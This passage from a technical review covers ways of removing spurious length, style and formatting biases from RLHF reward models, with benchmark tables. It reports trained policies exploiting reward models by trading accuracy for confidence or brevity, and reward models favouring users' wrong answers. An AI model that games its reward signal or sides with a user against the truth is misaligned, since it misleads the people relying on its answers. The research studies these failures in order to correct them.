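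χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative χ means that giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers targeted lower loss on the hard comparisons and higher loss on the easy ones, calculated the weights that should produce those changes, and trained a new model with them. In a more detailed version, they set 15 targets, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas.

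| Training | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

It makes sense to aim for lower accuracy on the easy comparisons because a model can get them right just by favouring the more elaborate style. With three targets, the gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on the normal comparisons, where the styles match, fell by 1.5 points. The new model therefore relied less on style but was no better at recognising a correct answer. The 15-target version raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which suggests that it was partly fitted to the benchmark that supplied its targets.

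This method lets researchers look up which training pairs caused a side effect. With three targets, accuracy collapsed on requests that look sensitive but that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this in a further experiment. The weights also reduced style bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to reflect properties of the pairs and not only of one model.

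### Removing a direction from the model

Developers may not have the training data, or may not want to train again. Fein and colleagues therefore change the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers h from which it calculates its score. To find the direction associated with length, they take verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems, average the states for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p, which they call a linear probe. They then remove it from the state of every new response:

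h(new) = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along p. If the score rises by 0.3 for each unit along p, a response 2 units along it loses 0.6 points, and one 5 units along it loses 1.5.

For DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The newer Skywork model built on Llama instead penalised verbose solutions to mathematics problems, and removing its length direction raised the correlation from 0.267 to 0.305. The same procedure can therefore correct a bias for or against length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues call this no worse than before, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

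The method worked less well on agreement with the user, which, unlike length, depends on the prompt. The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The direction that contributes to this error also helps the models endorse correct answers. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce the error without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

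SteerRM acts on smaller parts of the internal state. Sun and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to divide the state into features, identify those that respond to formatting, and switch them off while the model scores a response. Wang and colleagues quote SteerRM's main result for one Llama-based reward model, where hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 10.3 points, easy accuracy fell by 5.5 and normal accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain in hard accuracy was 13.2 points, but for that result Sun and colleagues chose the features using samples from RM-Bench itself.

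### When the feature carried information

Removing a feature lowers accuracy if the reward model used it as evidence of something the model can't measure directly. Fein and colleagues found an example when they added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers. A good reward model should favour high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer, for three strengths of removal.

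| Reward model | No removal | Half (α = 0.5) | Full (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the Qwen-based model, which had mostly favoured high confidence regardless of the answer. In the two Llama-based models, the same directions also contained information about which answers were right. Full removal destroyed much of that information, but half removal kept it. A developer can find the best removal strength only by testing on answers whose correctness is known.

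Length can also be informative, as in the legal answers where it was weak evidence that the citations had been checked. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on two methods of reducing the correlation between length and score. One balanced the training data, and the other trained separate parts of the model on length and on everything else. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

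### How correcting length can change confidence

A reward model that ignores length can still produce a worse policy than the biased model it replaces, because training will raise the policy's score in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* by Lamparth and colleagues examines this problem. Suppose the score is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. Before training, the policy's longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.4) and more accurate (correlation 0.3), while confidence and accuracy are unrelated.

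If the features follow a normal distribution, training with a KL penalty of strength β moves the average of feature j by

(1/β) × Σ over k of (weight of k × covariance of j and k)

With β = 1, confidence rises by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and accuracy rises by 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If developers remove length from the score, both rise by 1. Removing the length bias therefore makes the policy more confident and less accurate, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed, because the reward for length no longer lowers confidence or raises accuracy.

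If the policy's longer answers had been less accurate, the same correction would have improved accuracy. Testing on a fixed set of responses written by other models can't determine which case applies. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four starting policies that share a reward model, a correction and a test set. The outcomes range from better answers with no side effects to worse answers, even though every score calculated from the test set is the same in all four cases. Knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't help. Developers can make the test more informative by using responses from the starting policy itself and giving more weight to the high-scoring ones, but this works less well if training changes the policy a lot.

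The researchers also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens of the response. Each row of the table averages four runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, while TriviaQA requires short factual answers, and the policy also had to state how likely it was to be right.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Length (tokens) | MMLU (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Stated confidence (%) |
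|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61 | 56 | 80 |
| 4 | 188 | 61 | 52 | 82 |
| 8 | 170 | 62 | 41 | 84 |

Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at about the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy began raising its score through confidence instead of length. A plausible reason is that the reward model penalises hedging, which also makes responses longer.

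The drop in accuracy is better established than this explanation. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't measure whether the reward model gave the more confident answers higher scores. The penalty was also severe. At 8 points per 100 tokens, cutting an answer from 204 to 170 tokens raises its score by 2.7 points. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer an answer with that much of a lead 94 per cent of the time. Training may simply have traded accuracy for brevity. The accuracy figure for the strongest penalty is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 29 to 52 per cent, and the experiment used only one reward model and one starting policy.

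### A length correction that passed its own test

A correction can also change how a reward model treats length itself. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method that fits a smooth curve to the scores of many responses by length, then subtracts that curve from the scores. Across five reward models, this lowered the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval prompts.

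Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also generated 64 answers per prompt and measured the correlation within each set. They repeated this on school mathematics problems. A positive value in the table means the model tends to score longer answers higher.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
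|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, the dependence on length grew in three of the four newer models, but all four now favoured shorter answers. On mathematics, it grew in all four, and they favoured longer answers.

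Correcting reward scores for length can create a preference for brevity if the correction is estimated across different prompts. Suppose that answers to essay prompts average 600 words and score about 6, while answers to factual questions average 100 words and score about 1. Among answers to the same prompt, length makes no difference to the score. Across all the answers, the score rises by about 0.01 points per word, and the correction subtracts that amount. A 700-word essay then scores one point less than an equally good 600-word essay, because the correction treated a difference between prompts as a preference for length. In mathematics, harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted score falls with length and subtracting it rewards longer answers.

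The effect on the selected answers was small and mixed. On AlpacaEval, the corrected models' selections had length-adjusted win rates of 48.2 to 51.2 per cent against those of the uncorrected models. In mathematics, the AllenAI model selected a correct answer 71.5 per cent of the time before correction and 67.9 per cent after, while the rates for the other four models changed by less than a percentage point.

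The linear probe did better on the same test, probably because it compares long and short answers to the same prompt. It cut the average absolute correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four of the five models, but the AllenAI model's win rate was only 46.2 per cent, lower than with the fitted curve. The probe's average gain of 0.7 points on mathematics came almost entirely from DeBERTa. Three of the researchers had also helped to develop the probe, and the team used the fitted curve with a single untuned setting, so the comparison may favour the probe.

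Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that a bias had gone and nothing had replaced it. Twelve reported better results from a policy or from selected answers, but did not report how the other spurious features had changed. The researchers recommend testing every correction with best-of-N selection or a short training run, using at least two starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

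### Features that nobody has named

Most remedies require developers to know what they want to remove.

| Remedy | What developers have to supply |
|---|---|
| Crome | A language model that can list and edit what makes an answer good |
| Tie training | A way to change the feature without changing quality |
| Reweighting | Labelled pairs on which relying on the feature causes errors |
| Linear probe | Examples with more and less of the feature |
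| SteerRM | Responses with and without formatting |
| Length penalty or fitted curve | A measurement of the feature |

This is a serious limitation for community artefacts, because few of them have a name. A developer who has never heard of Kevin can't delete mentions of him from one reply in a tied pair or collect examples for a probe. Using replies with equal votes as ties wouldn't help either. If members give extra votes for mentioning Kevin, a reply that mentions him and gets 40 votes probably contains worse advice than one that gets 40 votes without him, so labelling the two as equal would still reward the mention.

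The recommended checks on a trained policy would not reveal Kevin either, because the policy could mention him in every answer without making its answers longer, more confident or more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues accept that such checks can rule out substitution only among the features that developers measure.

Crome and DIAL can both act on a spurious feature that nobody has named. Crome trains the reward model on pairs of off-topic answers labelled as ties, but the model may still give the feature a bonus on questions about baking. DIAL makes the model's internal representations of forum and assistant text similar, which can remove real differences in quality along with the community's habits.

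Reweighting may suit community artefacts better, because its target can be any set of labelled pairs. Developers could ask people from outside the subreddit to compare some of its replies, then calculate which training pairs make the reward model worse at predicting those choices and reduce their weight. If they read the pairs that lost the most weight, they might notice that many of the winning replies mention the same sourdough starter. This would work only if some of the replies the outsiders compared also mentioned the starter.
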